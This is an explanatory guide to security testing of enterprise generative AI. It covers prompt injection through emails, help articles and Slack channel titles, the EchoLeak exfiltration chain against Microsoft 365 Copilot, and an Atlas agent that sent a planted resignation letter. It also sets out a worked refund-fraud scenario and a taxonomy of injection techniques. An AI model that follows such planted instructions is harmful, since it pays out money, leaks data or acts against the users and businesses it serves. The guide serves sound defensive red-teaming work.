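# Security testing of generative AI in enterprises: combining attack and defence

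## What is an enterprise testing when it tests generative AI?

Security testing of generative AI means attacking a system built on a large language model, with the owner's permission, to learn what an outsider could make it do. A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding it. Early chatbots only answered questions, but companies have since connected models to mailboxes, document stores, customer databases and payment systems. A model that can take actions through such tools is called an *agent*.

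Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) reports that 53% of companies run agents or give a model documents retrieved for each question. The figure comes from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, an industry group that promotes its own security framework, so it warrants some caution. In the same briefing, only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into what their agents are permitted to access and which tools they use.

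An AI system's connections affect what an enterprise needs to test. A chatbot without tools can embarrass its owner, but an agent with a refund tool can also lose the owner's money, even if both use the same model. The enterprise therefore needs to attack the whole system, not just the model: the model, its instructions, the messages and documents it receives, the tools it can call and the permissions behind those tools.

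### What the model receives

The software around a model gathers everything the model will receive into one body of text, its *context*. In *SoK*, a survey that classifies injection attacks by how attackers build them, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The *system prompt*, s, is the standing instructions that a company gives the model before any user writes to it, u is the user's message, and d is everything the software fetches, including retrieved documents, web pages, emails and the results of tool calls.

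In the context, s, u and d form a single sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers usually separate the parts, but they are also made of tokens in that sequence, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. The model calls a tool in the same way, by writing a short structured text that names the tool and fills in the details. The surrounding software then carries out the call. A refund therefore begins as a few words of output, and any text in the context can influence those words.

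Take an online shop with a customer-service assistant. The assistant reads incoming email and chat, looks up orders and help articles, changes account details, sends replies and issues refunds. The items in its context have different authors, and developers intend the model to give them different weight. Damianakis and Psounis condensed the documents of several vendors into a ranking of authority, with the caution that it is not a standard. Applied to the shop, it looks like this:

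| What the assistant receives | Who can write in it | Authority the text should have |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, including the refund policy | The shop | High |
| Chat message | The customer in the chat | Medium |
| Email body | Anyone who knows the address | None |
| Help article | Shop staff, and anyone else with editing rights | None |
| Order record | The shop's systems, and customers through fields such as delivery notes | None |

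"None" means that the model should use the text only as information. It may learn from an email that a parcel is late, but it should not follow an instruction in the email to make a payment.

Developers train models to give a system prompt priority over a stranger's email. This makes models more likely to follow this ranking, but nothing enforces it. Damianakis and Psounis cite controlled measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

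*Prompt injection*, which exploits that weakness, is text from an untrusted party that makes a model act against the instructions of the company or the user. The injection is *direct* if the attacker types it as the user, here in the chat window. It is *indirect* if the attacker plants it in content that the model reads, such as an email, a help article or the delivery notes on an order. For a tester, the two differ mainly in who can carry out the attack. A chat attacker has to open a session with the shop, whereas an email attacker needs only the shop's email address and can write about somebody else's order.

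### From a customer's email to a refund

Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund only when the order record shows a lost parcel or a completed return. An attacker has bought and received a coat and wants a refund without returning it.

1. The attacker emails the shop about the coat. Most of the message is an ordinary complaint. One passage imitates a decision by the shop itself, so that the refund appears to have approval already.
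2. The shop's software collects the email and places its body in the context, after the system prompt, together with a request to handle the message.
3. The assistant looks up the order. The record comes back correct: delivered, no return.
4. The context now holds a policy that rules out the refund, a record that confirms the policy applies, and a passage that claims an exception. The model computes its next tokens from all of them. On some runs it writes a polite refusal, and on others it writes a call to the refund tool.
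5. The refund tool checks the call. The order exists, the amount matches, and the call carries the assistant's valid credentials. The tool pays.
6. The assistant sends a friendly reply and closes the case. In the log the payment looks much like the day's other refunds.

The shop's engineers had relied on the model to apply the refund policy, which it cannot do reliably, and had not built a check into the refund tool. The failure involved no leaked password or malfunctioning program.

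OpenAI has shown much the same sequence in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an exploit that OpenAI's own automated attacker found in testing. An email planted in the user's inbox directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

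### Injection, jailbreaks and who carries the loss

Prompt injection is easily confused with a *jailbreak*, an attempt to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by what the attack targets. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides instructions from an application or a user, so there can be no injection where there are no such instructions. Forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor or reveal a confidential system prompt is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak. An attack can also be both, as when someone gets past the shop's "orders and returns only" instruction to obtain weapon instructions.

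This gives a rough guide to who has to act. Only the model's developer can change what the model is trained to refuse. But the developer has never seen the shop's refund policy, and a model that refunds a customer who kept the coat breaks no rule the developer taught it. The shop is responsible for that harm because it chose to connect a public mailbox to a payment tool. So the shop can learn almost nothing about its refunds from a vendor's score for refusing harmful requests, however good the score is.

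The division is not strict. Jailbroken output appears under the shop's name, whoever trained the model. A developer can reduce injection risk for all its customers at once by training the model to ignore planted instructions, as OpenAI does with Atlas, but the shop still bears the remaining risk.

### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

Security teams have spent decades dealing with SQL injection, a flaw that looks similar. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a badly written program pastes it into its own command, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. This makes testing simple. The tester finds the flaw, a programmer rewrites the query, and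 the tester replays the same input to confirm that the flaw is gone.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, warned in December 2025 against applying this picture to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that every successful fix for older kinds of injection enforces a separation between data and instructions that the machine can make. A database, for example, handles a command differently from a stored value. In a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so there is no separation to enforce. Training a model to favour instructions, marking the data as data, and scanning for attacks all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

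David C proposes a different comparison, the *confused deputy*, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. The shop's assistant fits this well, because it is allowed to issue refunds and the emailer, who is not, uses it to get one. Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks the people who deploy it have to plan for that.

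For the tester, one consequence is that blocking a known attack phrase achieves little, since an attacker can reword it without end (Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible fifty-token texts at around 10^250). Another is that the same input can give different outputs, because software normally draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. Damianakis and Psounis build this into their statement of what the attacker is after:

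$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\big[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)=\mathrm{True}\big]$$

Here x is the attacker's text, and 𝒯(C, x) is the context with that text inserted. R is the response the model happens to produce on one run. JUDGE is a fixed rule for deciding whether R achieves the attacker's objective O, such as an unauthorised refund. The expression inside the supremum is the attack's probability of success, and the attacker searches all possible texts for the one that maximises it.

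That probability is close to zero or one for an SQL injection, but for an attack on generative AI it can be anything in between. If an attack works once in twenty runs, a tester who tries it once will most likely see it fail and record a pass. A repair likewise lowers the probability for some texts and leaves it unchanged for others. Because a tester can try only a few of the possible texts, the most successful attack found in testing gives a rough minimum for what an attacker could achieve, not a maximum.

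### Containable, probably not curable

The main sources all doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, but to different degrees. David C considers it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate it in the way they mitigated SQL injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks prompt injection first in its widely used list of risks. Its entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, calls it "unclear" whether fool-proof prevention exists, given the randomness in how models work. OpenAI goes further and considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among researchers that the problem is in practice "not solvable, only containable".

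This argument is not a proof, because it rests on how present models process text, and a different design could undercut it. The agreement between the NCSC and OpenAI does carry some weight, since their interests differ. The NCSC has no AI product to sell, whereas OpenAI would gain a good deal from being able to announce a solution, although a vendor also has some reason to keep expectations low.

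It makes little practical difference to a company whether a cure is impossible or just hasn't been found. David C advises risk owners to treat prompt injection as a *residual risk*, one that remains after every reasonable measure and that no product removes, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. In the same post, he suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. At the shop, that means assuming an anonymous emailer could issue refunds directly. A test cannot certify that this will never happen, but it can measure how often an attack gets that far and how much damage the surrounding system then allows.

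### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs that answers an employee's questions using the employee's own mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw that let an outsider use Copilot to extract a company's internal data, and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak* and note that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

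The attacker only had to send an employee one email, with no malicious attachment, and needed neither an account with the target company nor access to Copilot. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the message. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal material, and its answer would cause data to be sent to the attacker's server. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* describes the exposed data as anything in Copilot's context, which covered the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph (the interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data), and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

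Microsoft had safeguards in place, but they failed one after another. A classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts but missed this email, which read like routine business correspondence. Copilot then placed the outside sender's text in the same context as confidential files, with no boundary between them. A filter meant to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers missed one form of link. Finally, a browser policy limited which internet domains a page could contact, but the data got past it through a Microsoft service on the approved list. A test of any one safeguard against the obvious attack might well have found no problem, and the weakness showed only when someone attacked the whole chain.

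Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft had begun partial repairs by April, fixed its servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Customers had nothing to install, and a business that discovered EchoLeak in its own tests in February could not have repaired Microsoft's filters. It could, however, have reduced its exposure by changing the Office settings to keep Copilot away from external email. Aim Labs considers it very likely that organisations on the default configuration were at risk.

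Microsoft confirmed the EchoLeak vulnerability and that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore a working attack on a production system, demonstrated by researchers, with no known victim. Reddy and Gujral's technical account relies heavily on Aim Labs, whose page also offers a protective product. But Microsoft's advisory independently supports the main point, that an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network.

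Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection used for actual data theft in a production system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes regularly about such flaws, considers it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products. Aim Labs makes a narrower claim, which holds even if Willison is right, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or could extract only restricted kinds of data, while this one had neither limit.

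Willison calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three, since it sees customer accounts, reads strangers' email and writes replies. It can also issue refunds, and a fraudulent refund does damage even if no private data leaves the shop. A shop that checked only for the trifecta would therefore miss its most expensive failure.

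Known losses remain scarce. OWASP (2026) based the latest edition of its Top 10 on thousands of real-world incidents. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, although it would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending hard against injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers were uninterested or if successful attacks went unnoticed.

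There is at least evidence of attempted attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections on more than 12,000, or about one in 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. A company that waits for good loss statistics before testing may wait a long time.

### Attackers, defenders and both together

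Offensive testing, or *red teaming*, means attacking a system as an adversary would, but with permission, to test it. At the shop, red teamers would write the deceptive emails, plant text in a copy of the help articles, and count the refunds that result. Defenders use *controls*, which are any measures inside or outside the model that prevent, limit or detect an attack. Examples include training the model to resist injection, capping refund amounts, requiring staff to approve large payments, and setting alerts for odd patterns in the log.

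In many companies, attack and defence are separate jobs. The testers attack, write a report and leave, and the defenders work through the list. In *purple teaming*, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together, so that each attack serves to check and improve a defence. This suits prompt injection because a list of successful attacks is of little use on its own. If the shop blocks the wording of the coat email, the attacker can reword it. If the person who wrote the email works with the person who runs the refund tool, they can ask why the tool refunded an order marked as delivered. The answer helps against wordings that neither of them has thought of.

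One developer, OpenAI, tests its Atlas browser agent with an automated attacker. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It drafts a planted text, tries it on a simulation of the agent, and receives a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. It revises the draft several times in this way before choosing a final version. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it and also uses the traces to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the context and the safeguards around the model. OpenAI reports that this method found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Its post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

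An enterprise can copy only part of this. It usually cannot retrain the model it rents, and it cannot see the private reasoning that gives OpenAI's attacker its advantage. But it controls which mail enters the context, which tools the assistant can call and what those tools check before they act. It also knows which refunds are legitimate, and a tester needs that knowledge to judge whether an attack on the shop has succeeded.

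## How is an offensive test planned and run?

Companies usually organise offensive tests as *engagements*, in which a tester attacks a named system for an agreed period, under agreed rules, and reports the results. *AI security testing*, an online guide from another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, divides an engagement into eight steps. The tester defines the objectives, studies the system, identifies threats, writes attack scenarios, runs them and assesses the risk. The owner then makes repairs, and the tester checks them. The same steps would suit a test of an ordinary website, and testing a language model differs mostly in what counts as a finding.

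### Behaviour and bugs

Jason Ross, who works on product security at Salesforce and has red teamed generative AI for about four years, argues that testers should manipulate and assess a model's behaviour instead of looking for specific bugs. The main reason is that model output varies, according to TechTargetジャパン's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026), a Japanese trade report on one of his conference talks. The attacks also resemble persuasion more than code. In a *crescendo* attack, for instance, the attacker starts with harmless conversation and escalates slowly, so a tester can't point to one faulty message.

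*Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, a post by the security firm NVISO, supports Ross with an anecdote about an unnamed team. The team tested a chatbot against known jailbreak patterns, then released it with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. Two days later a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the automated tests did not include. The team had made the easy mistake of checking a list of attacks when it needed to check the rule. NVISO recommends stating the bounds of acceptable behaviour and testing whether the system stays inside them.

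Red teaming differs from benchmarking for a similar reason. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, while a red team looks for harm in one particular system, including harm that no benchmark covers. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) says that fixed prompt sets are useful for comparing models and noticing changes over time, but cautions that a model can pass most of them and still be insecure, or fail them because they suit a different kind of model. A benchmark could help the shop choose which model to rent.

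Ross's argument has a limit, because the missing check in the shop's refund tool is a specific bug, and probably the most valuable thing a tester could find there. Once the tool refuses refunds on delivered orders, the coat email fails whatever the model writes. NVISO likewise keeps conventional tests for the predictable software around the model, such as logins and rate limits. A good engagement tests both the model and this software.

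### Taking inventory

The tester begins by listing the model, its data sources, its tools and its permissions. In a personal blog post, *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the practitioner Devansh offers dozens of questions for this stage, including whether the company has trained the model further on its own data, who controls the documents that the software retrieves, and whether anyone can switch the agent off. Devansh thinks a company without the answers doesn't understand its system well enough to commission a useful test.

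Permissions are often broader than expected. The shop's assistant needs to read one customer's order, but its credentials may give it access to every order in the database. It needs to correct a delivery address, but the same tool may also change the email address that receives password resets. OWASP illustrates the risk with attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, which mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model.

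The tester should take these permissions from the systems that enforce them rather than from the system prompt, because a line there such as "never refund more than £100" is only an instruction. OWASP AI Exchange makes the same distinction.

### What can the attacker write to?

A *threat model* describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. For prompt injection, the important part is where the attacker can put text. An *entry channel* is any route by which outside text reaches the model. Ross mentions some that are easy to overlook, including internal wikis and even access logs, which record details that a visitor supplies.

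The shop should consider at least three attackers: an anonymous emailer, a customer who can also use the chat and delivery notes, and someone who can edit help articles, perhaps with a stolen staff password. The emailer is the most likely, because the attack requires almost no resources. The editor is less likely but could do more damage, since one altered article may enter the model's context whenever a customer asks about returns.

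After listing the channels, the testers choose which harms to test for. OWASP advises choosing outcomes that matter to the people who own the risk. For the shop, these might be an unauthorised refund, a stolen account, one customer's data in another customer's inbox, and a promise that the shop must honour. On the last of these, AI Exchange raises the question of whether a price quoted by a chatbot would be legally binding.

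The tester can now write *scenarios*, test cases that each consist of a legitimate task, an entry channel, an attacker's goal and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. In one scenario, the assistant handles a complaint about a coat, the attacker writes the email body, and the goal is a refund on a delivered order. Four channels and four harms give sixteen combinations, even before the wording of the email is varied. The shop will probably start with the combinations that move money. It should list the ones it skips, because AI Exchange treats an untested area as a finding.

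### Bare model, application or live workflow

The tester could send the coat email to three different targets, and might get a different result from each.

The cheapest target to test is the bare model, which the tester reaches through the supplier's interface without the shop's software. A tester can send thousands of prompts this way and compare suppliers. But the bare model has no refund policy to break or refund tool to call. Testing it alone can also overstate the risk, since the shop's filters might have blocked the email before it reached the model.

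The second target is the application, preferably a separate copy with the same components as the live one. AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the application's normal interface, so that they pass through its filters, and matching the live model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings. The shop should do most of its testing on this target, but a copy doesn't include the employees who work with the live application. If refunds above £200 need an employee's approval, a test on the copy can show whether the assistant asked for it, but not whether a tired employee with forty requests waiting would have given it. AI Exchange suggests testing how employees handle approvals by using false urgency, confusing requests or a large number of requests.

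Only the live workflow includes the real employees and alerts, and any changes made since it was copied for testing. A mistake there can hurt real customers, so the tester can run only a few careful attempts. Failures are also harder to explain because the tester can't switch off one component at a time.

OWASP's four phases are similar, but they split the application in two. The *model* phase tests the model alone. The *implementation* phase tests the measures around it, such as system prompt instructions, filters and the documents it retrieves. In the *system* phase, which OWASP's summary calls infrastructure assessment, the tester attacks the other components and their connections to the model. The *runtime* phase covers business processes, staff who trust the output too much, and interactions between several AI components. The phases don't have to run in strict order. A company that rents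 its model can do little about the first phase, so the shop would put most of its effort into the other three.

Agents need some additional tests. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, covers isolated model behaviour, complete workflows, dependencies between agents and real-world failures. OWASP lists twelve tasks for agents, several of which apply directly to the shop: taking control of the agent's permissions, bypassing the person or program that checks its actions, poisoning its knowledge base, and measuring how far the damage spreads. Another tests for *untraceability*, where nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted. The shop has only one agent, so it can skip the task on attacks between agents.

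These guides agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent. AI Exchange worked with the Cloud Security Alliance on the agentic guide. Ross co-leads OWASP's red team initiative and helped write its guide, according to his speaker profile at RVASec, a security conference. The guides are best read as the shared advice of one professional community. OWASP describes its guide as a list of techniques, not a full methodology.

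### How much should the tester know?

In a *black-box* test, the tester starts with what an outsider has, which at the shop is an email address and a chat window. In a *white-box* test, the tester also has the system prompt, the source code and a description of the active defences. In a *grey-box* test, the tester has some of this extra information.

Testers find more problems per hour when they know more about the system. A black-box tester may take two days to discover that refunds have a special case for damaged parcels. A tester who has the system prompt reads about it in the first minute and starts writing emails that exploit it. If the tester also has the source code, it might show that the refund tool never checks the delivery status, which is a finding before any email is sent. Testers also learn more from a failed attempt when they can see whether a filter or the model stopped it.

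The disadvantage is that the results reflect a stronger attacker than most the shop will face. If an attack depends on the exact wording of an internal approval code, an anonymous emailer would have to learn that code first. Treating such an attack as equal to one any stranger could carry out would distort the shop's priorities.

For a system like the shop's, the more informed test is usually better value, because the company pays its tester by the day, while attackers can take months and share what they learn. Secrets also leak, as they did within two days from the chatbot in NVISO's story. OWASP thinks black-box testing doesn't suit every application, and that a grey-box or *assumed-breach* test may be more useful when the model is deeply connected to business processes. An assumed-breach test starts from a point the attacker is assumed to have already reached. At the shop, the tester could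 place hostile text directly in the context, as though it had already passed the email filter, and see what the remaining controls do.

The shop can correct for the tester's extra knowledge afterwards. For each successful attack, the tester notes which internal facts it used, then tries to repeat the attack from an ordinary email account without those facts. Attacks that still work get a higher priority. The others show what damage an attacker could do if the shop's system prompt leaked.

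### Success rules that a program can check

Before the first attack, the tester needs to define success precisely enough that two people would agree on every result. Ideally, a program judges the results, because a run may produce hundreds of conversations. AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method. If an attack is meant to cause an action, it advises checking for the action as well as scanning the model's output. An assistant may write "I have refunded your order" without having called the refund tool, or refund the money without mentioning it.

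A first attempt at a rule for the shop might be "a refund record exists that no employee or customer requested". It catches a stranger who obtains a refund on someone else's order. But it misses the coat, because the attacker there is a customer and did request the refund. The shop needs a rule that covers both:

$$\text{success} \iff \exists\, r \in R:\ \neg Q(r)\ \lor\ \big(\neg P(r) \land \neg E(r)\big)$$

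R is the set of refund records created during the run. Q(r) is true if the customer who placed the order, or an employee, requested refund r. P(r) is true if the order record shows a lost parcel or a completed return, as the policy requires. E(r) is true if an employee approved an exception. The attack succeeds if any refund had no legitimate request or broke the policy without an employee's approval. For the coat refund, Q is true but P and E are false, so the program records the attack as a success.

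The program must take these facts from sources that the attack cannot alter. The assistant's own case notes are unsuitable because an injected email may have caused it to write "customer confirmed return". The tester's script specifies who really sent each message, which determines Q. A snapshot of the order from before the run determines P, and an approval log that the assistant cannot write to determines E. It also helps to try the rule on a legitimate refund and on a fraudulent one entered by hand, to check that it can tell them apart.

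Decoy data makes it easy to check whether the system discloses customer data. The tester creates a fictional customer with a unique phone number. If the number turns up in a reply to another customer, a text search finds it. A search for the exact digits would miss a number spelled out in words, so the search should also cover common variations.

Other harms have no such marker. Whether a reply promised compensation or merely expressed sympathy depends on its meaning, and AI Exchange accepts that some outputs need a person or another AI model to judge them. A model judge is fast, but it makes mistakes, and the attacker's text could influence its verdict too. OWASP warns that automated tools vary widely in how well they judge results and recommends manual review to catch both false alarms and missed attacks. The shop could let a model sort the replies and have an employee read every reply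 it flags as a successful attack, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Rules of engagement

The *rules of engagement* define what the tester may do, to which systems, and when to stop. Devansh recommends written authorisation with names, signatures and dates. His template also forbids financial fraud unless the client has explicitly included it. The test at the shop aims to obtain improper refunds, so a tester without written permission for this would be taking a serious legal risk.

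Most of the remaining rules keep the test from harming real people. The tester uses test accounts, fictional customers and a test version of the payment service that moves no money. On the live service, any refund should go to a card that the shop owns. The shop also needs separate limits on refunds and on the bill for using the model. An automated attacker can run up that bill overnight, and OWASP includes such "denial of wallet" attacks among the things to test. The payment system and the supplier's account settings should enforce these limits, since a tester's script can have bugs.

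The shop rents its model, and probably its email and payment services, from other companies, and it cannot authorise attacks on their systems. Devansh excludes outside services that the client doesn't control. The shop's own assistant is still in scope, but every test message to it passes through the model supplier's computers. The shop should therefore read the supplier's terms and ask for written permission if they leave any doubt. A separate account for testing is a sensible precaution, because a supplier might mistake the attacks for abuse and suspend the account that sent them.

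Devansh also wants critical findings reported immediately and test data destroyed at the end, but the shop should keep the attack texts and results to check repairs. Planted content needs particular care, because a hostile help article left in the system after the engagement is a real injection that could reach customers. Deleting the article may not be enough, since the search index can hold its own copy. AI Exchange recommends confirming that a deleted document has also gone from the index and any cache.

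### Running the test and recording it

The first runs contain no attack. The tester sends an ordinary complaint and a legitimate return, and checks that the assistant refuses a refund for the complaint and pays one for the return. AI Exchange points out that without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

Next, the tester bypasses the model and calls the refund tool directly, requesting refunds for a delivered order, for an excessive amount, and for someone else's order. This takes perhaps an hour and gives the same results every time. If the tool pays, the shop has found its most important weakness without having to write any deceptive emails.

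If a tester plants text in a help article and the assistant does not act on it, the assistant may have resisted the text, or the search may never have retrieved the article. AI Exchange advises adding the document through the normal route and confirming that the search retrieves it before testing whether the model acts on the planted text. The tester should also try articles that rank lower in the search, not just one certain to come first.

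The tester starts the scenarios only after this, running each one several times because results vary. Each run uses a clean copy of the data so that one attack's leftovers don't affect the next. For every run, the tester saves the attack text, the versions of the model and system prompt, the full context, the tool calls and the state of the records before and after. It also helps to note how far each attack got, including whether the email reached the context, whether the model called the refund tool, whether the tool issued the refund and whether anyone received an alert. A result of "failed" would not distinguish an attack stopped by an email filter from one that produced no refund only because the payment service happened to be offline.

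### Rating severity

OWASP suggests four levels: *critical* for immediate safety or security risks, *high* for significant effects that need a rapid response, *medium* for problems that need a planned repair, and *low* for minor issues to track. Companies can set their own definitions. For agents, AI Exchange also considers how much the agent can do without supervision, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it.

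These considerations can change how the findings are ranked. Suppose the coat email obtains a refund in one run out of twenty, while a planted help article makes the assistant give out a false returns address in one run out of fifty. The article may be the more serious finding, even though the refund happens more often and costs money at once. The false address can reach any customer who asks about returns until someone notices, and the shop may never recover the parcels.

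A low success rate offers little comfort when attempts are cheap. If an attacker sends n emails, each with probability p of obtaining a refund worth v, the expected loss is:

$$L = n \times p \times v$$

With 200 emails, a 5% success rate and a £120 coat, the expected loss is £1,200. The formula assumes that nobody intervenes, so an alert after the third refund would reduce the loss considerably. AI Exchange allows a company to accept a successful attack if it triggers an alert and the response comes quickly enough. It also advises against dismissing a result with a severe impact just because the tester saw it only once.

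Likelihood also depends on the channel. AI Exchange rates it as high wherever attackers have direct access to the input. For indirect injection, it depends on whether attackers can plant the text unnoticed. A public mailbox makes this easy, so the shop should rate the likelihood for email almost as high as for chat.

### A one-page plan for the shop

Devansh expects a full scope document to be 10 to 20 pages long. A single page can't replace that, but the people who approve the test will actually read it. The limits below are examples.

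| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn whether an outsider can use the assistant to obtain refunds, take over accounts or read other customers' data |
| Target | A copy of the application with the live model version, system prompt, filters, tools and permissions; then ten attempts on the live service |
| Attackers | Anonymous emailer; customer with an account; person who can edit help articles |
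| Entry channels | Email body, chat, delivery notes, help articles |
| Outside the scope | Email attachments; suppliers' own systems; real customers' accounts |
| Tester's knowledge | System prompt, source code and active defences; the tester then repeats each success from an outsider's position |
| Success: refund | A refund exists without a legitimate request, or against policy without an employee's approval |
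| Success: account | An account's email address differs from the snapshot, and its owner did not request the change |
| Success: data | A decoy customer's details appear in a message to anyone else |
| Success: promise | The assistant offers compensation that the policy does not allow; an employee confirms each case |
| Order of work | Normal cases; direct calls to the tools; retrieval check; attack scenarios; live attempts |
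| Safe conduct | Fictional customers, shop-owned cards, separate supplier account, written permission from suppliers where their terms require it |
| Spending limits | £500 in live refunds; £1,000 in model usage |
| Stop at once if | A real customer's data appears, money leaves the shop's own cards, or either limit runs out |
| Record | Attack text, versions, context, tool calls, records before and after, stage reached, alerts |
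| Severity | Four levels, based on loss, likelihood, persistence and reversibility; the tester phones the head of security about any critical finding the same day |
| Clean-up | Remove planted text from articles, index and caches; delete personal data; keep attack texts and results for retesting |

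## Which prompts should a human tester try?

The shop's plan lists the entry channels and the harms to test for, but not the prompts to try. With a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible texts of fifty tokens (two or three sentences), too many for even a machine to try them all.

Most possible prompts are gibberish, so picking at random would waste almost every attempt. Testers can instead collect attacks that worked elsewhere and change a few words, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that such a search stays close to where it started. Trying a hundred rewordings of an email that claims a manager's approval would teach testers a lot about claims of approval but nothing about emails that imitate a notice from the company's own software. Skill alone doesn't solve the problem either. In two public contests, only about 2% of the distinct attacks people submitted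 achieved their objective.

A tester can make the task manageable by sampling kinds of attack instead of wordings. For the shop, four properties are enough to describe each kind of attack: the entry channel, the attacker's goal, how the text is built, and the form of the conversation.

### Channels, goals and conversations

The shop should check its list of channels (email, chat, delivery notes and help articles) for small fields that nobody thinks of as messages. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that found a weakness of this sort in a simulated workspace on Slack, a workplace chat program. The attacker put its entire text in the title of an empty Slack channel. The agent read the title and invited the outsiders whose email addresses were in it to the workspace. At the shop, a customer's display name or the subject line of an email could carry an attack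 in the same way.

To choose goals, the tester can start from what the assistant can do. ASPIRE derives its list of goals from the tools that can change something, the data that persists between sessions and the outputs that could expose private information. At the shop, this gives the four harms already in the plan: an improper refund, a stolen account, a leak of customer data and an unauthorised promise. It also suggests a fifth, disclosure of the system prompt's internal rules, which does little damage alone but helps an attacker cause the other four.

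The attacker can also vary the timing of the attack. They can put the whole attack in one message or build it up over several, as in crescendo attacks, which start with harmless conversation. Or they can close one case and refer back to it later, hoping that the assistant will rely on its own earlier notes.

These forms need separate tests. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran paired tests on a group of commercial models, using single messages and longer conversations. The models ranked differently in the two tests and failed in different places. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products, and they studied safety failures in models, not refunds in a working application. Still, a shop that tests only single emails has little reason to assume its results hold in a long chat.

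### Six ways to build an injection

The way the text is built is the hardest property to classify, because an attacker can always invent new tricks. *PIAtlas*, the taxonomy Damianakis and Psounis present in *SoK*, classifies it by what an attacker can change without changing the request.

They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation, and chooses the form of its response. This is a simplified description of behaviour, and they don't claim that a model contains six such components. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class:

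| Class | What the attacker changes | What it might look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A direct order to pay, or to set the refund policy aside |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A passage laid out like an order record or a notice from the shop's software |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is | A request in code, in another language or split into pieces |
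| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim that a manager agreed, or that the customer urgently needs the money |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A claim that the assistant is in a simulation or a game |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | A demand for a fixed reply that leaves no room for a refusal |

The classes together contain 34 techniques, which are divided into 131 sub-techniques. Social engineering, for example, has seven techniques, including claims of authority, emotional appeals and urgency. A sub-technique is a recognisable form that a technique takes in real text.

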